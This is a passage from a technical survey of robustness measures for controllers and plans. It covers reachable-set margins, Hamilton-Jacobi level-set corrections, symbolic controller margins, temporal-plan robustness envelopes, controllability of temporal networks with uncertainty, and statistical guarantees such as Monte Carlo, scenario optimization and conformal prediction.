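For "always stay safe", the margin is the smallest signed distance across all the reachable sets. Over-approximating the sets can only lower this margin, while inner approximations can only raise it. Suppose the vehicle's final position must stay below 10, and a tool computes an outer interval of [7.5, 9.6] and an inner interval of [7.9, 9.1]. These give margins of 0.4 and 0.9, so the true margin, 0.7, must lie between them. If the two bounds have opposite signs, the verdict is still unknown, but the lower bound shows how large any violation could be.

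"Eventually" is harder, because different runs may succeed at different steps. Suppose the vehicle, with its original plan and disturbances, must be between 6.5 and 8.8 after the second or third step. Its reachable sets at those steps are [5.8, 7.2] and [7.7, 9.3]. Neither lies entirely inside the target, and the better one has a lowest signed distance of −0.5. But every run succeeds, because a vehicle that is below 6.5 after two steps moves forward by 1.9 to 2.1 on the third, which brings it to between 7.7 and 8.6.

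The separate sets lose the connection between a vehicle's position at one step and its position at the next. Splitting the second set at 6.6 restores enough of that connection to recover the true value, 0.1. Vehicles at 6.6 or above are already at least 0.1 inside the target, and those below 6.6 end the third step between 7.7 and 8.7, which is also at least 0.1 inside. Saoud and colleagues have only an approximate solution for reaching a target by a deadline, even for linear systems.

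Outer sets still give a valid but loose lower bound for "eventually". Taking inner sets step by step doesn't give a valid upper bound, since even the exact sets gave −0.5 here when the true value was 0.1. A simulation gives a valid upper bound for any requirement, because the minimum over all runs can't exceed the value of any single run.

### When the system can correct its course

So far the commands have been fixed in advance. If the executive can observe the position and choose each command accordingly, the natural measure is the margin it can guarantee with the best choices against the worst disturbances. For the vehicle's goal of 6 to 10 after the third step, the signed distance at the end is

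V₃(x) = 2 − |x − 8|,

and the value at each earlier step follows from

Vₖ(x) = max over u of [ min over w of Vₖ₊₁(x + u + w) ].

The executive picks u to maximize the result, and the disturbance w then takes the value that minimizes it. Suppose u can be anything from 0 to 3 and |w| is at most 0.1. Before the last step, a vehicle between 5 and 8 can aim for 8 and miss by at most 0.1, so its value is 1.9. Two good commands bring the vehicle into that range from any permitted start, so V₀ is also 1.9.

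The original plan has a margin of 0.7. Fixed commands adding up to 7.5 would have a margin of 1.2, so poor aim accounts for 0.5 of the difference. The remaining 0.7 comes from observing and correcting errors.

In continuous time, this calculation becomes a partial differential equation called the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, and its solution is the *Hamilton-Jacobi value function*. For avoiding an obstacle, the value records the smallest distance at any time in the run, so a close approach still counts after the system has moved away. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, write it as

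v(x, t) = inf over γ of [ sup over a of J ],

where a is the control over the whole run, J is the smallest signed distance to the obstacle, and γ is a strategy for the disturbance. The strategy can react to the control up to the present moment but can't look ahead. (The terms "inf" and "sup" generalise minimum and maximum to cases where no best choice exists.)

The method needs a level-set theorem, which connects the sign of v to whether the controller can avoid the obstacle. Hirsch and colleagues show that well-known versions of this theorem left out conditions they need. Jaime Fisac and Claire Tomlin co-wrote both this paper and earlier work that it corrects.

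One missing condition is that the velocities available to the disturbance must form a convex set, so that it can choose anything between two extremes. In the paper's counterexample, a point moves forward at constant speed towards an obstacle that is a single point straight ahead. The controller can push sideways with any strength from −1 to 1, but the disturbance can only push with strength −1 or 1. The controller can always miss the obstacle. It starts by not pushing, and since the disturbance has to push, the point drifts slightly to one side. The controller then pushes at full strength in that direction, and the disturbance can at best stop the point drifting further. But by switching rapidly between −1 and 1, the disturbance can bring the point arbitrarily close to the obstacle, so the value is zero, and under the older theorem the start would wrongly count as unsafe.

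The other condition is that obstacles must include their boundaries and targets must exclude theirs. Hirsch and colleagues make the same single point a target and let the disturbance take any strength from −1 to 1. The disturbance can then match the direction of the controller's first push, so the system never reaches the target. The value is again zero, however, which under an older theorem would mean that the controller could reach it.

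The second error is more serious in principle because it means predicting success when the controller can't guarantee it, while the first is only a false alarm. Both errors arise only when the value v is exactly zero. Under the corrected theorem, the controller wins only if v is strictly positive. Hirsch and colleagues say practitioners needn't be immediately concerned, and engineers can avoid the problem by requiring a clearly positive margin.

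### Margins for symbolic controllers

A symbolic controller divides the states into a finite number of cells and lists acceptable inputs for each cell. To build one, software uses reachability analysis to find which cells each input can lead to, then searches for inputs that satisfy the requirement. Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026) ask how much extra disturbance such a controller can withstand without being redesigned, in *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*.

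For a cell q and an input v, they take the over-approximated set R(q, v) that the system can reach in one step and define

η(q, v, A) = the largest ε for which R(q, v), enlarged by ε in every direction, stays inside A.

If the requirement is to stay safe, A is the set of states from which the controller can keep the system safe forever. If the requirement is to reach a target, A is the next layer of states on the way there. The two measures from the start of this section agree here because the extra disturbance shifts the next state directly. Likewise, the one-step vehicle plan's margin of 0.5 is the disturbance of 0.6 it tolerates minus the 0.1 already in the model.

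An earlier margin by the same team was stricter because the enlarged set could not touch any new cell, even a safe one. Smaller cells therefore made the earlier margin shrink, although they describe the system more accurately. Ait Si and colleagues compared the two margins on a vehicle whose input is its acceleration. With 1,600 cells, the largest earlier margin was between 0.118 and 0.129, depending on the number of inputs, and the new one was 0.899. With 12,800 cells, the earlier margin fell to between 0.031 and 0.047 and the new one rose to 1.5. Across all the settings, the new margin was about 7 to 54 times larger.

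Those figures are the best values over all states and inputs. In the same example, the margin falls to zero at some states, and a run's robustness is the smallest margin among the states it passes through. In the paper's other example, a mobile robot had to avoid two obstacles and keep returning to one region. Its margins ranged from 0 to 0.7, with an average of 0.0794, in addition to a modelled disturbance of 0.05. The computation took about five and a half minutes on a 56-core processor.

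Ait Si and colleagues prove that their margin is a sharp threshold for the construction. The perturbed system yields exactly the same controller if the perturbation stays below the margin, but if it exceeds the margin at any state and input, at least one of the sets used to build the controller changes. Exceeding the margin removes the guarantee without making failure certain. In the team's simulations, larger disturbances did drive the first vehicle out of its safe region and the robot into an obstacle.

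### Units and scaling

A margin that combines different quantities depends on their units. Suppose a rover ends its drive 0.7 metres inside its permitted area with 5 percentage points more battery charge than it needs. Position seems to be the tighter limit because 0.7 is less than 5, but if the distance is measured in centimetres, it becomes 70 and the battery seems tighter. The symbolic controllers have the same problem, because a margin of 1.5 allows an error of 1.5 in position and 1.5 in speed.

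Changing units can alter the size of the robustness value, and any ranking based on it, but not its sign, so the pass-or-fail verdict stays the same. One remedy is to divide each quantity by an error that engineers consider significant, such as 0.1 metres or 2 percentage points. The rover would then have a margin of 7 units in position and 2.5 in charge. Measuring the tolerable disturbance also requires a choice of scale when disturbances affect several quantities, and *Robust STL Control Synthesis under Maximal Disturbance Sets* allows a different scale for each dimension.

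*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for automated cars with 12 rules, covering matters as different as collisions, speed and comfort. The planner is for situations where a car can't obey every rule. It ranks the rules and compares two manoeuvres on the most important one first, moving to the next only if they tie, so it never has to weigh metres against kilometres per hour. Exact ties are rare, however, so a difference of 0.001 on one rule could override a huge difference on the next. The team therefore groups violations into intervals and treats those in the same interval as equal. They still had to set each rule's interval scale by hand and leave automatic scaling to future work.

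### How long a violation lasts

The minimum depends only on the worst moment. A car that strays 2 metres out of its lane for a fifth of a second gets the same value as one that stays 2 metres out for a minute. Ignoring duration has little effect on a proof that no violation can occur, but it is a serious limitation when a planner must choose between imperfect options.

Halder and colleagues compared eleven measures, including the standard one. In one test, a car had left its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle, and they drew 21 possible paths for its next few seconds. The standard measure gave the same value to all 11 paths that turned back towards the lane. A measure based only on time did worse and distinguished only the three paths that brought the car completely back. In a longer simulation at an intersection, the car guided by the time-based measure left the road and never returned.

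One alternative is to average over time, as Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016) did in a controller that repeatedly replans over a short horizon, partly because averaging makes the optimisation easier. But averages can understate a violation when a requirement has several parts. In an example from Halder and colleagues, one part has a value of −100 and another has 0.1. A measure called the power mean combines these into −50, which is only half the size of the violation.

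Their own measure adds a term for the duration of each violation before taking the usual minimum. With the settings in their traffic tests, each further step of 0.2 seconds counts as much as one more unit of distance. A car 2 metres out of its lane for one step would score −2, and one 2 metres out for six steps would score −7. Over 1,750 traffic scenarios, evaluating the lane rule for one path took 1.64 microseconds on average, compared with 0.87 for the standard measure. Total planning time rose only from 355 to 377 milliseconds.

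The new measure is sound in that it never gives a positive value to a path that breaks a rule, but the perturbation theorem no longer holds for it. If a car is 1 metre inside its lane at every step except one, when it is 1 centimetre inside, the standard value is 0.01. The new measure also takes into account that the car stays in its lane afterwards, so its value can be 1, even though a sideways push of 2 centimetres at that one step would break the rule. A planner can use such a measure to choose the least bad manoeuvre, but a guarantee against perturbations of a given size still requires the standard minimum.

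## How much delay and resource use can a timed plan tolerate?

The vehicle in the earlier examples could fail only by ending up in the wrong place, but a plan with a timetable can also fail because an action takes too long or uses too much of a resource. These problems often occur together, because a robot that spends longer driving also drains more of its battery. In *Robustness Envelopes for Temporal Plans*, Cashmore, Cimatti and colleagues (2019) show how to find every combination of durations and consumption rates for which a given plan still works. They call this set the plan's *robustness envelope*.

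Their example is a rover that starts with a full battery, drives to one site to collect data, and then drives to another to transmit it. The first leg takes at least 60 minutes, and the rover must arrive within 100. The second leg takes at least 120 minutes, and the rover must transmit within 200 minutes of collecting the data. Driving drains 0.4% of the battery per minute, and for simplicity nothing else takes time or energy. At top speed the trip takes 180 minutes and leaves the battery at 28%.

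### Plans as simple temporal networks

A planner could express this plan as a fixed timetable, with arrivals at exactly minute 60 and minute 180, but a real rover would almost never keep to it. A *simple temporal network*, or STN, sets limits on the time between events instead. The events, called time points, are the starts and ends of actions. Every constraint has the form

tⱼ − tᵢ ≤ b,

where tᵢ and tⱼ are the times of two events and b is a number. If the first leg starts at s and ends at e, the constraints e − s ≤ 80 and s − e ≤ −60 mean that it takes between 60 and 80 minutes. Dechter, Meiri and Pearl introduced these networks in 1991, and *Maximum Satisfiability of Simple Temporal Problems* (2026) puts the number of reported applications in the thousands.

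STNs are popular partly because contradictions are easy to find. Suppose the rover must finish both legs within 170 minutes. If it leaves at t₀, reaches the first site at t₁ and drives straight on to reach the second at t₂, the constraints are t₀ − t₁ ≤ −60, t₁ − t₂ ≤ −120 and t₂ − t₀ ≤ 170. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −10, so they can't all hold. An STN has a solution exactly when no loop of constraints has a negative total. A standard algorithm checks this in time proportional to the number of time points multiplied by the number of constraints (Hunsberger and Posenato, 2025, *Recent algorithmic advances in simple temporal networks with uncertainty*).

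In the STN plan that Cashmore and colleagues use, the first leg takes 60 to 80 minutes, and the second starts immediately afterward and takes 120 to 150 minutes. An STN plan is valid if every timetable that satisfies its constraints is a valid plan. The slowest timetable takes 230 minutes and uses 92% of the battery. The rover's reachable set of final charges is the interval from 8% to 28%, so its margin is 8 percentage points.

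### The rover's envelope

To compute an envelope, an analyst replaces some of the numbers with unknowns, called parameters. These can be in the plan, such as the lengths p and q of the two legs, or in the description of the problem, such as the drain rate r. At 0.4% per minute the battery lasts 250 minutes, so the envelope for p and q is

60 ≤ p ≤ 100, q ≥ 120 and p + q ≤ 250.

The transmission deadline never matters, because the first leg uses at least 60 of the 250 minutes and leaves at most 190 for the second.

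If the legs keep their original limits of 80 and 150 minutes and only r is unknown, the battery must last 230 minutes. The drain rate can then be at most about 0.435% per minute, which is about 9% above the expected rate. If p, q and r are all unknown, the battery condition is r(p + q) ≤ 100. Cashmore and colleagues believe theirs was the first method to compute formally which changes to the problem itself leave a plan valid.

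An envelope is a region, but it can also yield a tolerable disturbance once the analyst chooses how the delays will grow. Starting from the fastest plan, with r at 0.4, the rover can tolerate any one of these:

- a delay of 40 minutes on the first leg alone, where the limit is the arrival deadline;
- a delay of 70 minutes on the second leg alone, where the limit is the battery;
- a delay of 35 minutes on each leg;
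- a slowdown of about 39% on both legs, because 250/180 ≈ 1.39.

The last figure suits a cause that affects the whole trip, such as soft sand. It doesn't show that the second leg alone could take 58% longer. Using up part of one tolerance also reduces the others. If both legs take 20% longer, for example, the drain rate can rise by only about 16%.

These figures differ from the usual measure of time robustness in temporal logic. *Fast and Robust Temporal Logic Planning via ADMM-based Trajectory Optimization* (2026) describes that measure as how far the run can shift, earlier or later, without breaking the requirement. Shifting the rover's run by 40 minutes would mean leaving 40 minutes late, which uses no extra charge. A shift is therefore a poor model of slow driving, which uses more.

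### From plan to formula

For larger plans, Cashmore and colleagues have a program write out all possible executions as one logical formula. It has a variable for the time of each event and another for its place in the order of events. It also has a separate copy of every fact and quantity for each step, so the rover's four events need four copies of the battery charge. The formula has three parts:

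- N, the network's constraints on the timing and order of events;
- E, the effects of each event, including continuous changes such as the battery draining between events;
- O, the proof obligations, which are that every action's conditions hold when they should, every duration is permitted, interfering events are a minimum time apart, and the goal holds at the end.

If X stands for all the variables except the parameters, the envelope contains the parameter values that satisfy

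∃X (N ∧ E) ∧ ∀X ((N ∧ E) → O).

In words, at least one execution exists, and every execution meets its obligations. The first condition is necessary because a contradictory network, like the one with the 170-minute limit, has no executions and would trivially satisfy the second.

This formula defines the envelope but isn't directly usable, because it still refers to every possible execution. *Quantifier elimination* turns it into an equivalent formula about the parameters alone. For example, let p and q now be the longest legs a plan permits, and consider the statement "for every a from 60 to p and every b from 120 to q, 0.4(a + b) ≤ 100". The worst case is a = p and b = q, so the statement is equivalent to p + q ≤ 250, which doesn't contain a or b.

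General algorithms can do this for any combination of linear conditions, but their time and memory can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. For example, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 16 when n is 2, 256 when n is 3, and over 4 billion when n is 5.

Cashmore and colleagues tested their program on plans for an underwater vehicle, a solar-powered rover and a generator that needs refuelling. With four parameters, the program took between 8 and 68 seconds on each of the six rover problems but ran out of time on all six generator problems. With one parameter, it took 11 seconds on the smallest generator problem and 542 on the third, and ran out of time on the two largest.

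They conclude that a plan's length matters more than the number of parameters, since each extra step adds another copy of every variable. The generator results only partly support this, because going from one parameter to three on the smallest problem raised the time from 11 to 375 seconds. Checking a plan without parameters scaled better. Across 580 networks in which each duration could vary by up to 9% in either direction, the checking time rose gradually with problem size.

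### How this relates to reachability analysis

The method is effectively reachability analysis, though it isn't called that. Together, N and E describe every state the system can be in after each event, over all permitted timings, and the plan passes if none of those states breaks an obligation. If the parameters are treated as constant parts of the starting state, the envelope is a must-reach set, except that it leaves out values for which the plan has no execution. Cashmore and colleagues compare their formula to bounded model checking, which explores runs up to a fixed length, and point out that here the plan determines that length.

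This method differs from zonotopes and Taylor models mainly in giving an exact answer. The formula also covers every order of events that the network allows, so two actions that may finish in either order need no separate analysis. However, the physics has to be simple because the 2019 program accepts only linear conditions. It can't multiply a parameter by another unknown, as r(p + q) ≤ 100 requires. This limit comes from the software library the program uses, but Cashmore and colleagues left nonlinear dynamics to future work.

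### Independent ranges

An executive using the full envelope has to recalculate the remaining limits as it goes. For example, if the rover's first leg takes 90 minutes, the second can take at most 160. A *decoupled* envelope avoids this by giving each parameter its own range, such that every combination of values within those ranges works. For the rover, the ranges could be 60 to 100 minutes for the first leg and 120 to 150 for the second.

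This pair of ranges covers only 60% of the full envelope's area. It excludes a first leg of 60 minutes followed by a second of 170, although that trip would succeed. Cashmore and colleagues choose the ranges by maximising their total width, which is 70 minutes here. But allowing exactly 60 minutes for the first leg and 120 to 190 for the second also gives a total of 70, so a fairly balanced pair ties with one that has no tolerance on the first leg. Weighting the parameters can break the tie.

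The 2019 program computed the full envelope first and then fitted the ranges inside it, so it still had to perform quantifier elimination. The algorithm in *Efficient Anytime Computation and Execution of Decoupled Robustness Envelopes for Temporal Plans* (Cashmore, Cimatti and colleagues, 2021) avoids most of that computation by growing the ranges from a single point, the original plan. At each iteration, it widens one range in one direction, checks whether the new ranges still lie inside the envelope, and keeps the change if they do. When a range can't grow in either direction, the algorithm halves the step size for that parameter. It stops once every step size is smaller than a chosen precision.

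For the rover, suppose the precision is 1 minute and the algorithm finishes the first leg before starting on the second. The first step is the leg's original duration, 60 minutes. Extending the range up to 120 would break the arrival deadline, and extending it down to 0 would include impossibly fast trips, so the algorithm reduces the step to 30. A range of 60 to 90 passes. Smaller steps raise the upper end to 97.5 and then to about 99.4. The algorithm then widens the second leg's range to 120 to 150, and the battery limit prevents it from going further. If it finished the second leg first, it would extend that leg's range to about 189.4 minutes and leave no room for even a 2-minute delay on the first leg.

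Each test takes little computation because the solver only has to look for a counterexample, an execution that breaks an obligation while its values stay within the ranges. The program must still eliminate quantifiers from the condition that an execution exists, but this is the easier part and it does so only once. The algorithm is also *anytime*, so an executive can interrupt it and use the ranges found so far. On every problem it finished, the ranges reached over 70% of their final total width within 50 steps.

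Cashmore and colleagues compared the two programs on a task in which small robots assemble products and deliver them by a deadline. The problems had 1 to 33 parameters. With an hour for each problem, the new program solved 15 and the old one solved 3.

### Using an envelope while the plan runs

The 2021 team then used these ranges in an executive that replans as soon as an observed duration falls outside its range. They compared it with executives that replan when a duration differs from the expected value by more than a fixed percentage. In the simulations, preparing an order took several actions with average durations of 120 to 170 seconds and a standard deviation of 70 seconds. A robot that fell behind could drop the order and start one with a later deadline, but only if it detected the delay early enough.

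| Uncertain durations | Success with envelope ranges | Success with 20% tolerance | Success with 60% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.2% | 44.4% | 78.8% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 19.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 6.3% | 59.4% |
| 4 | 72.8% | 2.4% | 53.4% |
| 5 | 63.0% | 0.8% | 44.5% |

In successful runs, the executive replanned 0.1 to 0.2 times on average with the envelope and 0.4 to 1.1 times with the 60% tolerance. When battery use was uncertain instead, it succeeded in 99.2% of cases with the envelope and 86.8% with the 60% tolerance.

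The comparison probably overstates the envelope's advantage somewhat, because 60% was the widest tolerance the team tried and success was still rising with each increase. For these actions, that tolerance covers only 1 to 1.5 standard deviations, so ordinary variation often triggered a replan. Still, unlike a fixed percentage, the envelope's ranges can reflect how close a deadline is.

### Durations that nature chooses

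An envelope gives a reliable guarantee only if the executive can choose suitable times for its own actions without knowing the durations in advance. Eder's *Agile Controllability of STNUOs* gives an example where it can't. A delivery takes 10 to 20 units of time, and a parking permit has to be ready 3 to 4 units before the delivery arrives. A suitable permit time exists for every possible delivery time, so the envelope contains every value from 10 to 20 if the permit rule is a constraint in the network and the delivery time is a parameter.

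But the executive observes the delivery time only when the delivery arrives. If it gets the permit by time 7, a delivery that takes 20 will come too late. If it gets the permit after time 7, a delivery that takes 10 will come too soon. The rover avoids this problem because its second leg starts when the first one ends. Cashmore and colleagues left the connection with this kind of uncertainty to future work in both 2019 and 2021.

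A *simple temporal network with uncertainty*, or STNU, separates the timing of actions, which the executive chooses, from contingent durations, which are outside its control. Contingent durations vary within known bounds, and the executive observes them only when they end. The network is *dynamically controllable* if the executive has a strategy that satisfies every constraint however the contingent durations turn out, and that uses only what it has observed so far. *Quantifying Controllability in Temporal Networks with Uncertainty* (Akmal, Ammons and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the last condition by requiring that if two outcomes look the same up to some moment, the strategy does the same thing at that moment in both.

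Strong controllability is stricter and requires one fixed schedule that works for every outcome. Weak controllability requires only that each outcome has some schedule that works, even if finding it requires knowing the durations in advance. The delivery network is weakly controllable but not dynamically controllable.

Hunsberger and Posenato give an example that is dynamically but not strongly controllable. A technician drives 20 to 40 minutes to a client's house and does a repair that takes 30 to 90 minutes. The repair must start within 10 minutes of arrival, fall between 10:00 and 12:00, and finish within 135 minutes of the technician's departure. No fixed starting time for the repair works, because it must start within 30 minutes of departure if the drive takes 20 minutes, but can't start until 40 minutes after departure if the drive takes 40. But the technician can always meet the constraints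 by leaving at 9:30 and, on arrival, waiting 10 minutes if the drive took less than 35 minutes and 5 minutes otherwise.

In the example, the longest drive and the longest repair together take 130 of the permitted 135 minutes, so either could take up to 5 minutes longer without making the strategy impossible. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Optimising Bounds in Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty under Dynamic Controllability Constraints*, treat finding such limits as an optimisation problem. They look for the best bounds on the durations that keep a network dynamically controllable, and list robustness analysis among the uses.

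Akmal and colleagues instead measure how much of the uncertainty a single fixed schedule can handle. They look for the largest set of independent ranges of contingent durations that one schedule covers, and divide its volume by that of all the possible durations. In their example, a chemist has to add a substance within 10 minutes of the end of a reaction that takes 20 to 31 minutes. Adding it at minute 30 works unless the reaction takes more than 30 minutes, so this schedule covers 10 of the 11 minutes of uncertainty. (When the durations have known probabilities, planners can measure the plan's chance of success instead.)

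Checking dynamic controllability takes much less computation than computing a full envelope. The fastest known algorithm runs in worst-case time proportional to mn + k²n + kn log n, for n time points, m constraints and k contingent durations. Such algorithms used to return only yes or no. Hunsberger and Posenato's 2025 version also finds a set of constraints responsible for a failure, in the same worst-case time, so an engineer can see which deadline to relax or which duration to make more predictable. But an STNU represents only times, so a battery limit must be expressed as a time limit.

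### Parametric timed automata

A *parametric timed automaton* is a timed automaton, the model used earlier for plans, in which some of the constants in the clock conditions are unknown parameters. The aim is to find the parameter values for which the automaton meets a requirement. André's lecture slides, *Formal verification*, give a small example in which the answer is 2 × delay > 20.46 × period, which is a robustness envelope with two parameters.

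The same approach can find how long a process might take. *Execution-time opacity problems in one-clock parametric timed automata* (2024) adds a clock that never resets and a parameter d, and lets the automaton enter its final state only when that clock equals d. The possible total times are then the values of d for which the final state is reachable.

As with hybrid automata, no algorithm can decide for every parametric timed automaton whether some parameter values let it reach a given state. *Reachability and Liveness in Parametric Timed Automata* notes that this holds even with one parameter and three clocks compared with it. With one parameter and at most two clocks, the problem is decidable, according to *Parametric disjunctive timed networks* (2025). Here too, a plan without loops avoids the undecidability.

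Clocks are also less flexible than the numerical quantities in a planning problem. The rover's battery lasts for 250 minutes of driving, so a clock could stand in for it, but only because the rover never stops. If the rover waited 10 minutes between the legs, the clock would keep running while the battery wasn't draining.

### Planning for uncertain durations

These methods all analyse a finished plan, but a planner can also account for uncertain durations while building one. *Disjunctive Temporal Refinement Planning with Variable Action Duration and Execution Makespan Bounds* (Gardone and Cardona-Rivera, 2026) presents a planner that accepts a plan only if it works for every permitted combination of action durations. Users can also set upper and lower limits on the plan's total time. For example, a food shipment may need both limits because it spoils if it arrives late, and a shop may refuse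 it if it arrives too early.

The researchers tested two search strategies on modified problems from a 2002 planning competition. One solved more problems overall, while the other was generally faster when the shortest possible total time was known. The tests measured how many problems the planner solved and how quickly, so they don't show how often its plans would avoid a failure on a real robot.

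Some new robot systems still plan with much cruder timings. *BiPOP* (2026), a system for two-armed robots, gives every action the same duration, because the real duration depends on the arm's path and the robot's dynamics, which a later stage works out. A validation program checks each plan before execution and rejects any that violate the timing rules, but it uses the same uniform durations.

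## When is a probability of success a better measure than a worst case?

Suppose the vehicle from the earlier sections has to stop between 6 and 9.25 instead of between 6 and 10. Its plan, u = 3, 3, 2, can take it as far as 9.3, so the plan fails the worst-case test with a margin of −0.05. A one-step plan with u = 8.2 has the same maximum and margin. But the three-step plan overshoots only if the vehicle starts very close to 1 and all three disturbances are close to 0.1. If the start and the disturbances are independent and every permitted value is equally likely, this happens in about 1 run in 30,000. Under the same assumptions, the one-step plan fails in 1 run in 160, because it overshoots when the start is close to 1 and its single disturbance is close to 0.1.

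The worst-case margin can't separate these plans because it doesn't account for how likely each combination of errors is. It is also useless when the errors have no firm limit. Engineers often model noise with a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, which gives even enormous errors a tiny but nonzero probability, so almost any plan can fail under that model.

However, a probability depends on assumptions that a worst case doesn't. If a slipping wheel causes the same error at every step, the worst case of the three-step plan is still 9.3, but the plan fails in 1 run in 480, 64 times as often as with independent errors.

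### Running the plan many times

The simplest way to estimate a plan's chance of success is the Monte Carlo method, which repeatedly draws the unknown quantities at random, simulates the plan, and counts the successes. Fox, Howey and Long tested plans this way in 2006, in work that Percassi and colleagues cite as an analysis of how sensitive plans are to errors in the timing of actions. The random variations have to match how the executive times actions. If it starts each action at a fixed clock time, a late finish can make two actions overlap, but if it waits for the previous action to end, the same delay postpones all the actions that follow.

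Percassi and colleagues vary the starting state instead. The three outcomes described earlier divide the possible starts into validity, executability and failure regions. They define robustness as the probability that the start lies in the validity region, where the plan reaches its goal. The distribution of starts can come from historical data or a model of the uncertainty.

For the car that must stop between positions 99 and 101, the estimated success rate was 99% to 100% with a slow plan and 54% to 60% with a fast one when the drag and acceleration settings had errors of up to 1%. With errors of up to 5%, the rates fell to 18–22% and 9–12%. The slow plan does better because it mostly keeps the car below the speed at which drag begins in the model. Both plans would fail a worst-case test at 5%, although the slow one is about twice as likely to succeed.

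### What 300 successes prove

Those ranges come from Bayesian estimation, which starts with a prior, a distribution describing the analyst's beliefs before the trials. Percassi and colleagues use a uniform prior, under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After S successes in N trials, the updated belief is a Beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and N − S + 1.

Suppose a plan succeeds in 300 trials out of 300. The parameters are then 301 and 1, and the probability that the true success rate is below p is p³⁰¹. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

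p = 0.05^(1/301) ≈ 0.990,

so there is a 95% probability that the plan succeeds at least 99.0% of the time.

This still allows rare failures. If a plan fails once in 1,000 runs, there is a 74% chance that 300 trials will show no failures. The three-step vehicle plan would have a 99% chance of passing all 300 trials, and even the one-step plan would have a 15% chance. Raising the lower bound to 99.99% takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

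The bound also applies only to starting states and errors drawn from the same distribution as those in the trials. If the simulator leaves out wheel slip, successful trials provide no evidence about what happens when a wheel slips, however many are run.

### Traffic signals and a two-armed robot

Percassi and colleagues tested their method on ten traffic-signal plans for a main road in Yorkshire, using 90 scenarios based on sensor data from weekday mornings in early 2022. Success rates differed considerably between plans made for different days. The plans aim for certain numbers of vehicles to pass along the road, but getting close to those numbers is often good enough. The team therefore also found the smallest tolerance around the goal at which a plan succeeds 90% of the time. This was typically about 5% using the observed success rate and about 20% using the lower end of the Beta interval.

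Much of that gap probably comes from having only 90 scenarios. The observed rate reaches 90% with 81 successes, but the lower end of the interval reaches it only with at least 87. With 1,000 scenarios, the corresponding numbers would be about 900 and 919.

The other test did use 1,000 scenarios, and the two estimates barely differed. A two-armed Baxter robot had to bend a jointed object into a given shape. The team added random errors with a standard deviation of 15 degrees to each of the ten angles in the object's initial pose. They describe the plans as generally robust, but the scale on their chart of success rates ends at about 0.3, so the plans apparently missed the exact goal in most runs. They say the errors don't represent any physical system, so the results show how the method works but reveal little about a real Baxter.

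### Slack in the right place

For timed plans, Brooks, Reed and colleagues (2015), in *Robustness in Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, argue that the position of the slack matters more than the amount. They timed small wheeled robots moving one unit along a grid. A window from 5.5 to 7.5 seconds would cover 91.70% of the forward moves. A window from 7.5 to 11.5 seconds is twice as wide but would cover only 6.02%.

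Brooks and colleagues then had two robots take turns at a T-shaped junction, with 50 real runs for each of several deadlines. An older measure called flexibility, which adds up the slack in the timetable, rose steadily as the deadline got later but had no obvious connection with the success rate. They also simulated 1,000 runs, drawing each travel time from the measured distribution and starting every action as early as the constraints allowed. The simulated success rates were too low, but they followed the real ones much more closely than flexibility did.

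The team attributes this to the simulation treating travel times as independent. But a robot that is fast on one leg tends to be fast on the next, while one that stops slightly short of its target may need longer to adjust afterwards. Assuming independence made the estimate too pessimistic here, but in the vehicle example it makes the estimate too optimistic if a slipping wheel affects every step.

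Sometimes a formula can replace the simulation. In *Computing Robust Plans in Continuous Domains*, Fritz and McIlraith (2009) work backwards through the plan to find what must be true at the start for it to succeed, much as one computes a backward reachable set, but they leave the random quantities as symbols. In one of their examples, an agent has 14 units of money and spends 3 before trying to buy an item whose price follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 10 and variance 2. The agent can afford the item if the price is below 11, and the standard formula gives this a probability of 0.7602.

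Working backwards also shows which random quantities affect the goal and which conditions are independent, so their probabilities can be multiplied. In preliminary tests on shopping problems, the method used exponentially less time and memory than sampling forwards. When several conditions depend on the same random quantity, it may have to resort to sampling.

### Reachable sets estimated from data

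Sampling can also estimate a reachable set when no usable equations exist. The guarantee then has two layers:

P( V(R̂) > ε ) ≤ β.

Here R̂ is the estimated set and V(R̂) is the probability that a new run ends outside it. The outer probability is taken over the random samples used to estimate the set. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, at most 5% of samples would produce a set that misses more than 1% of future runs. Statisticians call this kind of guarantee *probably approximately correct*.

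*Scenario optimization* finds the smallest set of a chosen shape that contains all the samples. For the vehicle, this could be the shortest interval containing the final positions of 300 simulated runs. An interval has two adjustable numbers, its centre and its width, and the guarantee holds if

(1 − ε)³⁰⁰ + 300ε(1 − ε)²⁹⁹ ≤ β.

For β = 0.05, this gives ε ≈ 0.016. If the interval lies inside the goal, then with 95% confidence at least 98.4% of future runs will succeed. This bound is weaker than the 99.0% above because the same runs both determine the interval and test it.

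The *holdout method* builds the set from one group of runs and tests it on another. If none of M fresh runs falls outside, ε is at most ln(1/β)/M, or about 0.010 for 300 runs and β = 0.05. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with a form of scenario optimization that re-solves the problem after removing each sample in turn. Both methods used 3,000 samples and β = 10⁻⁹. For a six-variable model of a quadrotor, the best split of samples between building and testing gave ε = 0.019, and every split took less than a minute. The other method took about five and a half hours and gave 0.051. However, testing on only ten runs raised the holdout method's ε to 0.874.

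*Conformal prediction* starts with any estimate of the set and uses fresh runs to adjust its size. Suppose an engineer predicts that the vehicle will end at 8.5 and wants an interval that contains 95% of runs. She simulates 99 runs, sorts their distances from 8.5, and uses the 95th smallest as the interval's half-width. Averaged over all possible groups of 99 runs, such intervals contain at least 95% of new runs. But about one group in 20 gives an interval that contains less than 91% of them.

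A guarantee for a particular group has to allow for this variation. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) shows that conformal prediction with such a guarantee can produce the same sets as a version of scenario optimization that discards the most extreme samples. The paper also corrects an earlier comparison that set the conformal error rate after counting the misses. The user must choose this rate in advance or accept a weaker bound. For 300 runs without a miss and β = 0.05, the paper's formula gives ε ≈ 0.029, compared with 0.010 for the holdout method.

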